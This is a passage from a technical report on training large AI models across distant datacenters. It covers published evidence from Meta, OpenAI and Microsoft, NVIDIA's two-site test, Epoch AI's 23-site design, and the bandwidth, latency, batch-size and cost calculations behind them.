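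The exchange between replicas needs far less capacity than this. If the rings pass through each building once, training the two-trillion-parameter model in the earlier example would send about 7.3 terabytes from one building to the next in every step. Spread over 20 seconds, that is roughly 3 terabits per second, less than a five-thousandth of 16 petabits per second. The link would have to be faster than that, because the exchange must fit into the part of the step when gradients are ready, but bandwidth alone would not limit the method to neighbouring buildings.

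Li and colleagues expect Meta to need to connect regions more than 200 kilometres apart, so they studied the effects of longer links. They connected clusters through spools containing up to 500 kilometres of fibre and found that most exchanges took longer in direct proportion to the distance. They then simulated a run with 100,000 GPUs. Raising the delay between buildings from 50 to 1,000 microseconds, the delay over about 200 kilometres of fibre, made each step 7 per cent longer when data parallelism crossed the link and 10 per cent longer when pipeline parallelism did. When the network also lost 0.02 per cent of its data packets, the increases were 30 and 93 per cent respectively, because the system had to wait for each lost packet to be resent. Lost packets may be a bigger obstacle than delay alone. In Meta's datacenters, losses between regions are more than 20 times as common as within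 a building.

For mixture-of-experts models, pipeline parallelism can be a better choice than data parallelism for the long link. These models have many parameters, which makes their gradients large, but adding experts does not increase the size of the results that pass between pipeline stages. In a test with 128 GPUs, 128 experts and links reduced to a ratio of 1:16, training was 49 per cent faster when pipeline parallelism, rather than data parallelism, ran between the clusters.

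Meta's more recent announcements cover longer distances, but they report no long-distance training results and name no model that Meta has trained between distant campuses. *Networking 2026* (@Scale, 2026), the programme for Meta's August networking conference, refers to clusters "growing to over a million accelerators across regions" and to tests of a new transmission method on long links. In October, Sunkad and Baldonado (*OCP Summit 2026*, 2026) presented equipment for "multi-site clusters" and regional networks for longer distances.

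## OpenAI and Microsoft: GPT-4.5 and the Wisconsin–Atlanta link

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has said that it trained its GPT-4.5 model on more than one cluster, but it has given almost no details. Its partner Microsoft, which has built supercomputers for OpenAI since 2019, has described a network between distant datacenters at some length, but its announcements don't name any model trained over it. GPT-4.5 cannot have been trained in the linked datacenters, because it came out about eight months before the first of them opened.

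### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as its largest model to date. *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), the launch announcement, mentions the hardware once, as "Microsoft Azure AI supercomputers". Azure is Microsoft's cloud business. The plural suggests several machines, but the announcement gives no number or location.

OpenAI also presented the model in a live broadcast. Kryś and colleagues cite a passage about seven and a half minutes in as their evidence that OpenAI combined the computing power of several datacenters. They add that the distances between the datacenters are not public.

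The fullest account is *Pre-Training GPT-4.5* (2025), a recorded discussion among OpenAI staff. Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, explained that the training run needed more computing power than a single cluster could supply, so "we had to go to multicluster training." OpenAI could not reuse exactly the same software as for GPT-4 and changed, among other things, how it managed the state of the run.

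Tootoonchian's remark does not by itself establish that the run was split between sites, because two clusters can stand in neighbouring buildings. The phrase "several datacenters" is stronger evidence, but it could still mean several buildings on one campus. Google specified separate sites for Gemini Ultra, but OpenAI does not seem to have done so for GPT-4.5. SemiAnalysis placed Microsoft's largest training cluster of 2024 on an Arizona campus that was due to get more buildings, though it did not connect this campus with GPT-4.5. What OpenAI has disclosed is consistent with either a run across buildings on one such campus or a run between states.

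OpenAI also did not disclose how it divided the work. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, an article about the launch, lists the training methods, architecture and number of parameters as undisclosed. Without the number of parameters, outsiders cannot calculate the size of the gradient, and therefore how fast the links between the clusters had to be.

It is not certain that the training was synchronous. Almost six months before the launch, SemiAnalysis reported that GPT-4 and all the other leading models had used synchronous training, but it expected OpenAI to loosen the coordination between campuses. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), a paper that OpenAI staff co-wrote, describes large synchronous jobs that take up most of a datacenter, "or even multiple datacenters in the same grid". This is weak evidence that GPT-4.5 was trained synchronously, because the passage describes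 training jobs in general. It also gives little indication of how far apart the datacenters are, because places as distant as Wisconsin and Georgia belong to the same grid.

OpenAI was more open about what went wrong. Early in the run, training was so slow that the projected finish was roughly two years away, until the team fixed several problems. One bug was tempting to ignore because it caused a crash only once every hundred or thousand steps. Tootoonchian said the staff could barely keep up with the software, and he named better fault tolerance as the first need for a run ten times larger. Meta had similar trouble with about 98,000 GPUs, mostly because of the number of machines. OpenAI did not say how much of its trouble came from joining clusters.

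OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-5, may have needed fewer clusters than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* argues that OpenAI used less computing for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's. A developer that has spread one run over several clusters can therefore use fewer for the next model if that model needs less computing to train or the clusters have grown.

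### From plans to buildings

In September 2024, SemiAnalysis reported that Microsoft and OpenAI planned to connect several very large campuses and run giant training jobs across the United States. It expected them to be the first with a multi-gigawatt computing system. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said in Transformer in March 2025 that Microsoft had signed contracts worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its datacenters. He took the two companies' actions as a sign that they had worked out how to train across several datacenters. The two reports should not count as independent confirmation, since Patel is behind both. The fibre contracts are evidence that the companies were preparing for this kind of training, but not that they had finished a model that way.

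Microsoft has since completed much of the construction. Its datacenter near Atlanta began operating in October 2025, and its first in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, was fully running by June 2026. SemiAnalysis had expected the Wisconsin campus to become larger than all of Google's Ohio sites combined. OpenAI has also turned to other partners for large sites. In late 2025, Epoch AI put OpenAI's Stargate datacenter in Abilene, Texas, at 240 megawatts, with 1.2 gigawatts planned.

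### Fairwater's three networks

Fairwater is a family of datacenters that Microsoft designed for AI. The Wisconsin and Atlanta sites are roughly 700 miles (1,100 kilometres) and five states apart, according to the technology news site GeekWire. Microsoft says that a Fairwater site can hold hundreds of thousands of NVIDIA GPUs in a single cluster, which is plausible for Atlanta. A rack of 72 GPUs uses about 140 kilowatts, so the 636 megawatts that Epoch AI estimates for the site's computing equipment would power about 4,500 racks, or 330,000 GPUs.

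The design separates traffic into three layers:

| Layer | What it connects | Speed Microsoft gives |
|---|---|---|
| Rack | 72 GPUs | 1.8 terabytes per second for each GPU |
| Site | All the GPUs in one Fairwater cluster | 800 gigabits per second for each GPU |
| Between sites | Fairwater sites, older supercomputers and other Azure datacenters | Up to 400 terabits per second for the whole network |

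The GPUs in a rack share more than 14 terabytes of memory. A model with two trillion parameters takes up 4 terabytes, and training needs four to ten times as much, so one replica would fill two or three racks.

The site network uses Ethernet, the standard technology in office networks, with only two tiers of switches. Microsoft built the datacenter on two storeys to shorten the cables between racks. The network spreads the packets of one message over many paths. An overloaded switch can cut a packet short instead of dropping it, so the receiver can quickly request the missing data.

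The third layer is the AI Wide Area Network, or AI WAN, a set of optical links that Microsoft reserves for AI. Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud and AI business, gave the figure of 400 terabits per second in a speech at the company's Build conference in 2025. Microsoft's later announcements of the Wisconsin–Atlanta link do not give its capacity.

Microsoft says that in older designs all traffic had to use the site network, whatever the job required. Customers can now send each kind of traffic over the layer that suits it. Microsoft does not specify which exchanges belong on which layer, but the network speeds allow only infrequent exchanges, such as the gradient exchange between replicas, to cross between states. If 330,000 GPUs all used their full 800 gigabits per second, they would send about 260 petabits per second, some 650 times the capacity of the whole AI WAN.

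Mark Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, describes the training as synchronous data parallelism, but he was explaining what the network is for and did not refer to a particular run.

The network looks fast enough for models of the size developers have described so far. For a model with two trillion parameters, each site would have to send a 4-terabyte gradient, which would take 0.08 seconds at 400 terabits per second. The distance would add about 6 milliseconds each way if the cable ran straight. Both delays are small compared with a training step of several seconds.

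But Microsoft says its linked sites will support models with hundreds of trillions of parameters. With 100 trillion, the same exchange would take 4 seconds, even if Wisconsin and Atlanta used the entire 400 terabits per second. SemiAnalysis assumed in 2024 that links between regions would reach about one petabit per second, which would cut the time to 1.6 seconds. Models that large would need a faster network than the one Guthrie described, longer steps, or less frequent exchanges.

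Microsoft's best-known figure for the network is 120,000 miles of fibre, but its two announcements describe the figure differently. *Infinite scale* refers to more than 120,000 new fibre miles across the United States in a year. *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says that Microsoft built some of the network's cables and repurposed others it had bought years earlier. Network operators usually count fibre miles strand by strand, and one cable can contain hundreds of strands, so the figure is not the length of a route. On a 700-mile route, 120,000 miles would come to about 170 strands, but Microsoft's total covers the whole country.

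Carrying 400 terabits per second would take only 7 to 20 fibre pairs, based on the 20 to 60 terabits per second that SemiAnalysis gives as typical for one pair. Most of the cost of a new route comes from permits and digging, so a company that digs a trench tends to lay far more fibre than it needs at first.

Microsoft chose a location with a reliable grid connection for the Atlanta site and left out the generators and battery systems that would normally protect the GPUs. It expects power to be available 99.99 per cent of the time, which allows for about 53 minutes of outages a year. In a synchronous run across both sites, an outage in Atlanta would also stop the chips in Wisconsin, unless the software could continue without the lost replicas. Google and Meta have described software that does this for smaller groups of chips, but Microsoft has not described an equivalent for a whole site.

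### Has anyone trained a model across both sites?

Alistair Speirs, a general manager at Azure, made Microsoft's most direct claim when he said "it's a network of sites supporting that one job". This is less specific than Jeff Dean's account of Google's synchronous runs. A second site could support a job without exchanging gradients at every step, for example by generating synthetic training data, testing early versions of the model or producing attempts for reinforcement learning.

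Microsoft has this wider use in mind too. *Infinite scale* describes the AI WAN as allowing "dynamic allocation of diverse AI workloads" and keeping more GPUs busy. If one site is full, a customer can place some work where chips are free. GeekWire adds that Microsoft can spread its electricity demand in the same way. These are good reasons to build the network even if no developer trains one model synchronously in two states. This wider use could also make a model's total compute harder to count if one site only produces synthetic training data.

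Some of Microsoft's other claims need correcting or qualifying. Nine months after Dean described Google's training runs across several metropolitan areas, Russinovich said of training across regions that "nobody's really run into that problem yet". His explanation was that nobody else had reached Microsoft's scale. Microsoft also said that linked sites could finish jobs in weeks instead of months, but gave no measurements.

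A training run using all of both the Wisconsin and Atlanta sites could not have begun before spring 2026. Microsoft announced the link between them in November 2025, before the Wisconsin datacenter was finished. According to TMTPost's *微软美国威斯康星州数据中心投运*, a Chinese news report from June 2026, Microsoft finished bringing the equipment there online only in April of that year. WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026) reported the building's completion in June. Parts of the Wisconsin cluster may have worked earlier.

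The link between the Wisconsin and Atlanta sites is documented, but as of December 2026 there appears to be no public record of a named model trained across both. Microsoft has said that the network will serve OpenAI and its own Superintelligence Team, among others, but this doesn't show how those customers divide their training runs.

Such a run could have happened without becoming public, since companies disclose so little about where they train. But developers may also not have needed one yet. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) estimated for Epoch AI that Atlanta alone could complete 23 GPT-4-sized runs every month. Using Epoch AI's figures for the GPT-4 cluster, that is roughly 4 × 10^26 FLOP a month, so the site would pass the 10^26 threshold in about a week. The largest run that Epoch AI knew of in late 2025, for xAI's Grok 4,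 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which Atlanta could match in about five weeks.

Lee expected that by the end of 2027 the Wisconsin site could complete more than 225 GPT-4-sized training runs a month. A developer with access to either site would have reason to combine them only for a run much larger than GPT-4's, or if other work occupied many of the chips.

Microsoft said in 2025 that it was building more Fairwater sites around the United States and would connect them to the same network. *Microsoft's AI buildout* (Hess, 2026) reported 88 new Microsoft datacenters in July 2026, but that total does not show how many are Fairwater sites or how many the AI WAN connects. If OpenAI trains a model across several Fairwater sites, a facility-based threshold would apply to Microsoft as the operator of the buildings, while a developer-based rule would apply to OpenAI.

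### Anthropic, Amazon, xAI and Chinese developers

There is less evidence about other developers. In 2024, SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was already carrying out plans to extend training from one site to several campuses, as were Google and OpenAI. The report did not come from Anthropic, and it did not link the company's plans to a particular model or location. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic, like OpenAI, has historically relied on larger technology companies to build its datacenters, so a different company may also operate them.

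Amazon's Project Rainier in Indiana has seven datacenter buildings on more than 1,200 acres (about 5 square kilometres). GeekWire calls this approach similar to Microsoft's, but the seven buildings form one complex. In that respect, Rainier is closer to Meta's clusters of neighbouring buildings than to Microsoft's link between Wisconsin and Georgia.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is the clearest example of a developer that kept to one location. Kryś and colleagues use its Grok 3 model to illustrate training by one company in one place. Epoch AI put xAI's Colossus datacenter in Memphis at 350 megawatts in late 2025, with plans for 1.5 gigawatts. xAI avoided part of the wait for a grid connection by generating hundreds of megawatts itself. It later took electricity from the grid when demand was low and used its own generators at peak times. Lee expected a second facility, Colossus 2, to have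 more than twice Atlanta's computing capacity by the end of 2026.

Generating power on site is therefore an alternative to spreading a training run across sites, up to a point. When Epoch AI looked at the question, it knew of no planned AI datacenter with more than a gigawatt of off-grid generation, because anything larger would need major infrastructure such as a big gas pipeline.

Chinese developers have published useful details about training, but the examples in these outside studies concern efficiency rather than location. SemiAnalysis cites a ByteDance run that fell from 40 to 30 per cent of its chips' top speed between steps 7,500 and 19,000, as one chip after another slowed down. It recovered after engineers removed the slow chips and restarted from a saved copy. Epoch AI cites DeepSeek's use of batches of up to 63 million tokens for its V3 model. Neither example shows how many sites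 the developer used, or in which country. The country can matter a great deal because some Chinese developers also use datacenters abroad, where US export rules may apply.

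## How far apart sites can be: NVIDIA's 1,000 km test and Epoch AI's 4,800 km design

Google, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft have not published how much a training run slows down when its sites are far apart. The clearest public measurement comes from the chipmaker NVIDIA, which trained a model in two datacenters about 1,000 kilometres apart and compared the speed with that of a single site. For longer distances and more sites, most of the evidence comes from calculations and simulations. The most detailed is Epoch AI's design for a run across 23 sites on a 4,800-kilometre ring of fibre.

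### NVIDIA's test between Chicago and Ashburn

NVIDIA used Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters. It first trained the model on 3,072 GPUs in one of Oracle's datacenters in Chicago, then split the same number of GPUs equally between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia. Epoch AI dates the test to May 2025. A signal took 21 milliseconds to make the round trip between the two sites.

The GPUs did the model's arithmetic at 51 per cent of their top speed with one site and 49 per cent with two, so the two-site run kept just over 96 per cent of the single-site speed. At that rate, a run that takes 100 days at one site would take about 104 days at two.

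NVIDIA's table lists 1,536 GPUs per site, but its text gives 1,500, and 375 servers with eight GPUs each would make 3,000 in total. The difference probably doesn't affect the result, because the 51 and 49 per cent figures measure speed per GPU and show the same loss.

NVIDIA does not say how long either run lasted, how long a training step took or how much data the link could carry, so outsiders cannot tell whether the result required an unusually fast link. NVIDIA also sells the GPUs and networking equipment, and it published the result to promote new versions of its training software. The test used about 3 per cent as many GPUs as Meta's 98,000-GPU test. NVIDIA claims that its products could eventually combine more than 500,000 GPUs in several datacenters.

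Still, NVIDIA's test measured a real training run split between two named places. It also shows how easily such a run can involve several companies and jurisdictions. NVIDIA trained the model, Oracle operated the datacenters, and the two sites were in different states.

### How NVIDIA limited the slowdown

NVIDIA's software keeps tensor parallelism inside each site, where links are fast, and uses several techniques to make the gradient exchange between sites more efficient.

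One technique is a two-level all-reduce, which first combines the gradients within each site. Each GPU then holds its site's total for one part of the model. It exchanges that total with the GPU that holds the same part at the other site and adds the two. The GPUs at each site then share the combined totals with one another.

Only the swap uses the long link. At two bytes per parameter, the whole gradient takes up 680 gigabytes, and each site sends the other that much in every step, however many replicas it holds. If a site with eight replicas sent each one's gradient separately, it would send 5.4 terabytes.

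NVIDIA also keeps a complete set of the training algorithm's records at each site, divided among the GPUs there, so each site can update its parameters after the exchange without fetching anything else over the long link. Salpekar and colleagues also gave each of Meta's replicas a complete set, mainly so that the run could survive failures.

The software also sends the gradient in pieces. During the second half of a step, the GPUs work backwards through the model, so they finish the gradients of the last layers first and can send them while still calculating those of earlier layers. Suppose the GPUs compute for 10 seconds in each step and the exchange takes 3 seconds. A step would take 13 seconds if they sent nothing until the end, but little more than 10 if they send each piece as soon as it is ready, because most of the transfer then happens while they are computing.

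With the same 10-second step, NVIDIA would have needed a link of roughly 544 gigabits per second in each direction to send 680 gigabytes within the step. The 21-millisecond round trip would be 0.2 per cent of the step, so the delay of a single exchange would explain little of the 4 per cent loss. The rest would have come from limited bandwidth, repeated delays or imperfect overlap, but NVIDIA does not give a breakdown.

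### A formula for distance

The time for an exchange has two parts:

exchange time ≈ fibre length × 5 µs/km + bits sent ÷ bandwidth

The first part is the latency, and the second is the time needed to send the data.

Fibre length is measured along the cable route, which can be much longer than the distance on a map. A signal would take 10 milliseconds to make a round trip over 1,000 kilometres of fibre, but NVIDIA measured 21 milliseconds. Either the cable followed a route of up to 2,100 kilometres or equipment along the way added some of the delay.

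*Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula but reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. The researchers simulated training a 175-billion-parameter model on 8,192 GPUs across two datacenters. With NVIDIA's H100 chips, training took about 26 times as long when the sites were 1,000 kilometres apart as when they were 300 metres apart. With the older, slower A100, it took about 4 times as long. The researchers recommend keeping sites 10 to 100 kilometres apart.

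The difference from NVIDIA's result seems to come from how often the sites have to wait. In the simulation, the sites exchange gradients layer by layer in many small messages. The model's full gradient is 350 gigabytes, or 3,500 pieces of 100 megabytes. If each piece had to arrive before the next one left, a 5-millisecond delay per piece would add 17.5 seconds to every step. Sending the pieces one after another without waiting would add only 5 milliseconds in total. Papavasileiou and colleagues leave grouping gradients into larger messages to future work.

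NVIDIA's measurement is better evidence than the simulation about whether training can work at 1,000 kilometres. The simulation is still a useful warning that poor scheduling can multiply a small delay. It also shows that faster chips make the problem worse, because they finish their calculations sooner and leave less time to exchange data in the background. Corning employees wrote the simulation paper, which promotes hollow-core fibre that cuts the delay by a third, and Corning sells optical fibre.

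### Epoch AI's 23 sites

Epoch AI asked whether a developer could train one model with 10 gigawatts of power without getting it all in one place. It picked 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and imagined a datacenter beside each one. The plants are in nine states, from Wisconsin to Georgia. Epoch AI doubts that these particular plants would offer that much power, and uses them only to show that the capacity exists.

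The sites would hold about 3.7 million GPUs. Running at 30 per cent of their top speed for 100 days, the GPUs would perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP, about 100 times as much as was used to train Grok 4. At this scale, splitting the run would do little to make any one site look small, because even the smallest would perform 10^26 FLOP in about a week.

The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters, of which it uses 4 trillion for each token, and it trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. Each replica stays within one site, and the sites exchange gradients after every step over links of 6 petabits (6 million gigabits) per second in each direction. With 16 bits per parameter, the calculation is:

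- Travel time: 4,800 km × 5 µs/km = 24 ms
- Sending time: 72 × 10^12 × 16 bits ÷ 6 × 10^15 bits per second = 192 ms
- Total: 216 ms

Epoch AI assumes batches of 1.1 billion tokens, so the run needs about 1.8 million steps. Finishing in 100 days allows about 4.8 seconds per step. Even if the exchange did not overlap with computation, it would add about 4.5 per cent, or four and a half days, to the run.

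Signal travel takes only 24 of the 216 milliseconds. Epoch AI allows 250 milliseconds for the exchange, long enough for a signal to travel 50,000 kilometres through fibre, more than the circumference of the Earth. With unlimited bandwidth, distance alone would therefore not prevent data parallelism. On links of 6 petabits per second, sending the data would leave 58 of those 250 milliseconds for travel, enough for about 11,600 kilometres.

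The required bandwidth is harder to achieve. It is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable, and 15 times the 400 terabits per second that Microsoft reports for its whole AI network. At that speed, sending the gradient would take 2.9 seconds, or about 60 per cent of the training step. Meta reports higher capacities for the links between its regions than Epoch AI's design requires, but those regions may be close together, whereas neighbouring sites in Epoch AI's design are about 210 kilometres apart on average.

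Epoch AI also assumes that only about one packet per exchange will need resending, which would add a millisecond. In Meta's simulation of long links, lost packets slowed training far more than this. The design also makes no allowance for failed hardware, although at the interruption rate Meta reported for Muse Wonder, a training run on 3.7 million GPUs would be interrupted about every 46 seconds.

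### One trip round the ring or two

The 24 milliseconds in Epoch AI's calculation cover only one trip around the ring. An ordinary ring all-reduce needs almost two, one to add up the gradients and one to share the sums. With 23 sites, this takes 44 rounds of passing data to the next site, or about 46 milliseconds. *CrossPipe* also counts two rounds for a ring of two datacenters.

Epoch AI avoids the second trip by using both directions at once. It cuts the gradient into 23 pieces and assigns each piece to a different site for collection. The partial sums for a piece travel towards its collecting site from both sides, each covering half the ring in 11 rounds. That site adds them and sends the result back in both directions, which takes another 11 rounds. The exchange takes 22 rounds, or about one trip around the ring if the sites are evenly spaced.

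The assumption is therefore reasonable, and the design does not depend on it. Each link has to carry only 22/23 of the gradient in each direction, which takes 184 milliseconds. Two ordinary rings in opposite directions, each carrying half the gradient, would send the same amount of data almost twice as far. This would take about 230 milliseconds in total, still within the 250-millisecond limit. A single one-way ring would take about 413 milliseconds.

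### How large a batch can be

Batch size matters more to the design than distance. Larger batches mean fewer steps, and so fewer exchanges between sites. But in a very large batch, much of the text gives redundant information about how to change the parameters, so the model needs more text overall.

Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, measured this effect by training about 400 small language models. They use the formula

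*D* = *D*min × (1 + *B*/*B*crit)

where *D* is the number of tokens a model needs to reach a given quality, *B* is the batch size and *D*min is the smallest number of tokens that would be enough, with small batches. *B*crit is the critical batch size. At this size, a run needs twice the minimum number of tokens, and increasing the batch further saves few steps.

Bergsma and colleagues found that the critical batch size grows with roughly the square root of the amount of data. They estimate it at 0.0471 × *D*min^0.462 sequences of 2,048 tokens, where *D*min is the amount of data in tokens. For 2,000 trillion tokens, this gives 1.1 billion tokens per batch, the figure Epoch AI uses.

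That is a very long extrapolation, since the largest training set in the experiments had about 550 billion tokens, less than 1/3,600 of Epoch AI's. Bergsma and colleagues are somewhat reassured by an earlier study in which Zhang and colleagues used different methods and found almost the same exponent, 0.47. But *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) argues that the theory behind the critical batch size no longer fits the way developers adjust the size of updates during training.

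Batches in published work are also much smaller. DeepSeek-V3's reached 63 million tokens. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) got good results with batches of up to 100 million tokens, but only with two newer optimizers (the algorithms that turn gradients into parameter changes). Quality fell with AdamW, the standard optimizer that Bergsma and colleagues used. The largest model in these experiments had 72 billion parameters, a thousandth as many as the model in Epoch AI's design.

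Khona and colleagues give one reason a mixture-of-experts model, such as the one Epoch AI imagines, might tolerate larger batches. If the model sends each token to 8 of its 256 experts, each expert processes only about 3 per cent of the batch. But the parts of the model that process every token must still tolerate the full batch.

With DeepSeek's batch of 63 million tokens, a step on Epoch AI's machine would take about 0.27 seconds. The exchange would still take 0.216 seconds, because the gradient is the same size regardless of batch size. Without overlap between the exchange and computation, the run would take 179 days instead of 100. Overlap would help a lot, but it could not easily cover the whole exchange, because the GPUs usually spend about two-thirds of a step calculating gradients, which is only 0.18 seconds here.

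This comparison makes small batches look worse than they are, because it keeps the number of tokens the same. By Bergsma and colleagues' formula, training on 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion would achieve only as much as training on about 800 trillion in very small batches. The table applies their formula to runs on Epoch AI's machine that reach the same quality, with no overlap.

| Tokens per batch | Computing time per step | Tokens needed | Total time |
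|---|---|---|---|
| 63 million | 0.27 s | 880 trillion | 79 days |
| 100 million | 0.43 s | 920 trillion | 69 days |
| 200 million | 0.86 s | 1,020 trillion | 64 days |
| 1.1 billion | 4.8 s | 2,000 trillion | 105 days |

On these figures, the best batch size would be about 200 million tokens. The exchange would then add 25 per cent to the computing time, compared with 4.5 per cent in Epoch AI's design, but the run would finish 40 days sooner. The 4.5 per cent figure therefore understates how much the distance slows training, because much of the delay comes from extra computing. That extra computing would also count towards a model-based threshold, even though it would not improve the model.

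The table relies on the same long extrapolation as Epoch AI's design. It also assumes that the GPUs work equally well with small batches, which is doubtful. If 3.7 million GPUs shared 63 million tokens, each would get only 17 tokens per step, and keeping them busy would be hard even on a single campus.

### Why tensor parallelism fails at 1,000 kilometres

Tensor parallelism requires chips to exchange data inside every layer, and a test in *CrossPipe* shows how little time they have to do it. Groups of four chips took 38 milliseconds to run one portion of text through eight layers, or 4.75 milliseconds per layer. The layers were the same size as those of Llama 3 70B, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model.

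If a developer split each of these layers between two sites joined by 1,000 kilometres of fibre, the chips would need two all-reduces per layer just to run text forwards through the model. Each all-reduce takes two rounds of 5 milliseconds, so the chips would wait 20 milliseconds for every 4.75 milliseconds of computing. Even with unlimited bandwidth, they would be idle 81 per cent of the time, or about 90 per cent with the delay NVIDIA measured between Chicago and Ashburn.

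Overlapping communication with computation would not help much, because the chips cannot continue with a portion of text until they have the combined result. They could work on other portions while they wait, but they would need enough memory to hold several in progress at once.

### Pipeline parallelism between sites

Pipeline parallelism is more promising, but its main difficulty is idle time. Chips normally alternate between running one portion of text forwards through their layers and running another backwards. When results have to cross a long link, the chips at the other end may sit idle until the results arrive. In a fixed schedule these waits recur, because one late result delays the next.

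*CrossPipe*, by researchers at ETH Zürich, describes software that measures the delay and bandwidth of the links and schedules the work accordingly. It can start more portions early so that the chips have work while they wait for results. It also splits the backward calculation in two. The chips first calculate what the neighbouring stage needs, then use later gaps to calculate the gradients for their own parameters.

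The researchers tested this on 32 chips in a single supercomputer, using software to imitate slow links between two datacenters. The new schedules cut training time by up to 33.6 per cent compared with standard schedules that used the same amount of memory. Part of the gain came from better message handling, and when the standard schedules had this too, the largest saving was 21.9 per cent.

The delays in these tests went up to 76 milliseconds, the time a signal takes to travel through about 15,000 kilometres of fibre. With larger batches and twice the memory for intermediate results, the chips took 0.115 seconds per portion of text at this delay, compared with 0.108 with no delay. Low bandwidth again slowed the chips more than distance did, raising the time to 0.145 seconds when the link was also limited to the equivalent of about 105 gigabits per second.

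*CrossPipe* generally favours pipeline parallelism over data parallelism for the long link. In a simulation of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3, pipeline parallelism was up to three times as fast when the link carried only 4 gigabytes per second, but its advantage became negligible above 1,024 gigabytes per second. The simulation probably exaggerates the difference, because it did not let the data-parallel exchange overlap with computing, whereas NVIDIA's software does.

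*GeoPipe* used real equipment over a shorter distance. Researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications trained models with 13 and 72 billion parameters on 64 of Huawei's Ascend chips. The chips were in three datacenter regions connected by 120 kilometres of optical links, which carried 3.2 terabits per second in total. Tensor parallelism stayed inside each server of eight chips, and only pipeline traffic crossed between regions.

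Like *CrossPipe*, the software starts processing extra portions of text early, within the limits of the chips' memory. It reduced the share of time that chips spent idle by up to 78.91 per cent, but shortened the average step by about 9 per cent. Both figures could hold if the chips had previously been idle about 11 per cent of the time. The delay over 120 kilometres is only 0.6 milliseconds, so the test is weak evidence for how the software would perform between sites 1,000 kilometres apart.

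The network in *GeoPipe* also avoided the packet losses that slowed pipeline parallelism so much in Meta's simulation. The Beijing team used equipment that pauses senders when a link is full, instead of dropping packets. When the researchers halved the speed of one switch port to cause congestion, no packets needed resending.

The choice of method also affects how much of the model each site holds. In a data-parallel run, every site has at least one complete copy of the model, while in a pipeline run across sites, each has only some of the layers. *GeoPipe* suggests that a company could keep the first and last layers, which handle its private data most directly, in its own datacenter and rent chips elsewhere for the rest. A law that applies where someone makes or keeps a copy of a model could therefore treat the two methods differently.

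### What the long network would cost

Epoch AI estimates that the network for the 23 sites in its design would cost $410 million. About $290 million is for laying the fibre, mostly for digging. The other $120 million is for switches, with about 240 at each site.

Epoch AI compares the network's cost with about $90 billion for building the datacenters. It bases that estimate on an industry guide to 19 markets, which gives an average construction cost of $11.7 million per megawatt of computing equipment. The design's 10 gigawatts also include cooling and electrical losses, so Epoch AI divides that figure by 1.35, which leaves 7.4 gigawatts for computing and a cost of about $87 billion. One of its footnotes gives 7.7 gigawatts, but with either figure the network adds about half of 1 per cent to the construction cost.

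The network estimate is probably too low because it omits the transceivers that convert electrical signals to light and back. At 800 gigabits per second per channel, a 6-petabit link needs 7,500 channels, each with a transceiver at both ends. The whole ring would need 345,000 transceivers, so every $1,000 in the price of a transceiver would add $345 million to the estimate.

Epoch AI also leaves out the amplifiers that keep the light strong over long distances, which it expects to cost less than $5 million. But each fibre pair normally needs its own amplifiers, and the design has about 120 pairs. If the estimate is for one pair, the amplifiers would cost roughly $290 million to $580 million in total.

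A network ten times as expensive as the one in Epoch AI's design would still cost less than 5 per cent as much as the buildings, and the racks of GPUs would cost another $150 billion. Permits could be a bigger obstacle than money, since the fibre would have to cross many state borders. Epoch AI expects developers to keep building single sites of up to about a gigawatt, and to prefer several connected sites only for clusters above 10 gigawatts.

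These designs all need dedicated, very fast links. Epoch AI calculates that over an ordinary business internet connection of 10 gigabits per second with a 100-millisecond delay, sites could exchange gradients within a second only for models of up to about 560 million parameters. To train larger models over such links, developers have to exchange much less data.

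## Google DeepMind's training run across four regions on ordinary links

Epoch AI's limit of 560 million parameters applies when sites exchange gradients at every step. Google DeepMind has trained a model about 20 times as large, with 12 billion parameters, over slower links by exchanging much less data. The run covered four regions of the United States with 2 to 5 gigabits per second between them. According to Google's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), existing internet connections between datacenters can more or less provide this bandwidth without a purpose-built network.

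*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical details. It also covers many smaller experiments, and several of its best-known figures come from simulations, not from the four-region run.

### The DiLoCo update

Google DeepMind published the first version of DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication) in 2023. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) traces the idea to federated learning, in which many consumer devices train a shared model on data they cannot pool. DiLoCo instead uses groups of datacenter chips, which Google calls learners.

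Each learner has a complete copy of the model and trains it for *H* steps without exchanging anything with the others. It uses an ordinary optimizer such as AdamW, called the inner optimizer. The learners process different text, so their copies drift apart. After *H* steps, each learner *m* calculates how far its parameters, θ, have moved:

Δₘ = θ(start) − θₘ(after *H* steps)

The system averages these differences over all *M* learners:

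Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) / *M*

A second algorithm, the outer optimizer, then treats Δ as a gradient and uses it to update the starting parameters. All the learners continue from the updated parameters.

Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00, and two learners move it to 0.90 and 0.94. Plain averaging would lower the parameter by the average change, 0.08, to 0.92. DiLoCo's outer optimizer also adds part of the changes from earlier rounds, so it moves the parameter further when successive rounds change it in the same direction. Google's researchers found that this produced much better models than plain averaging.

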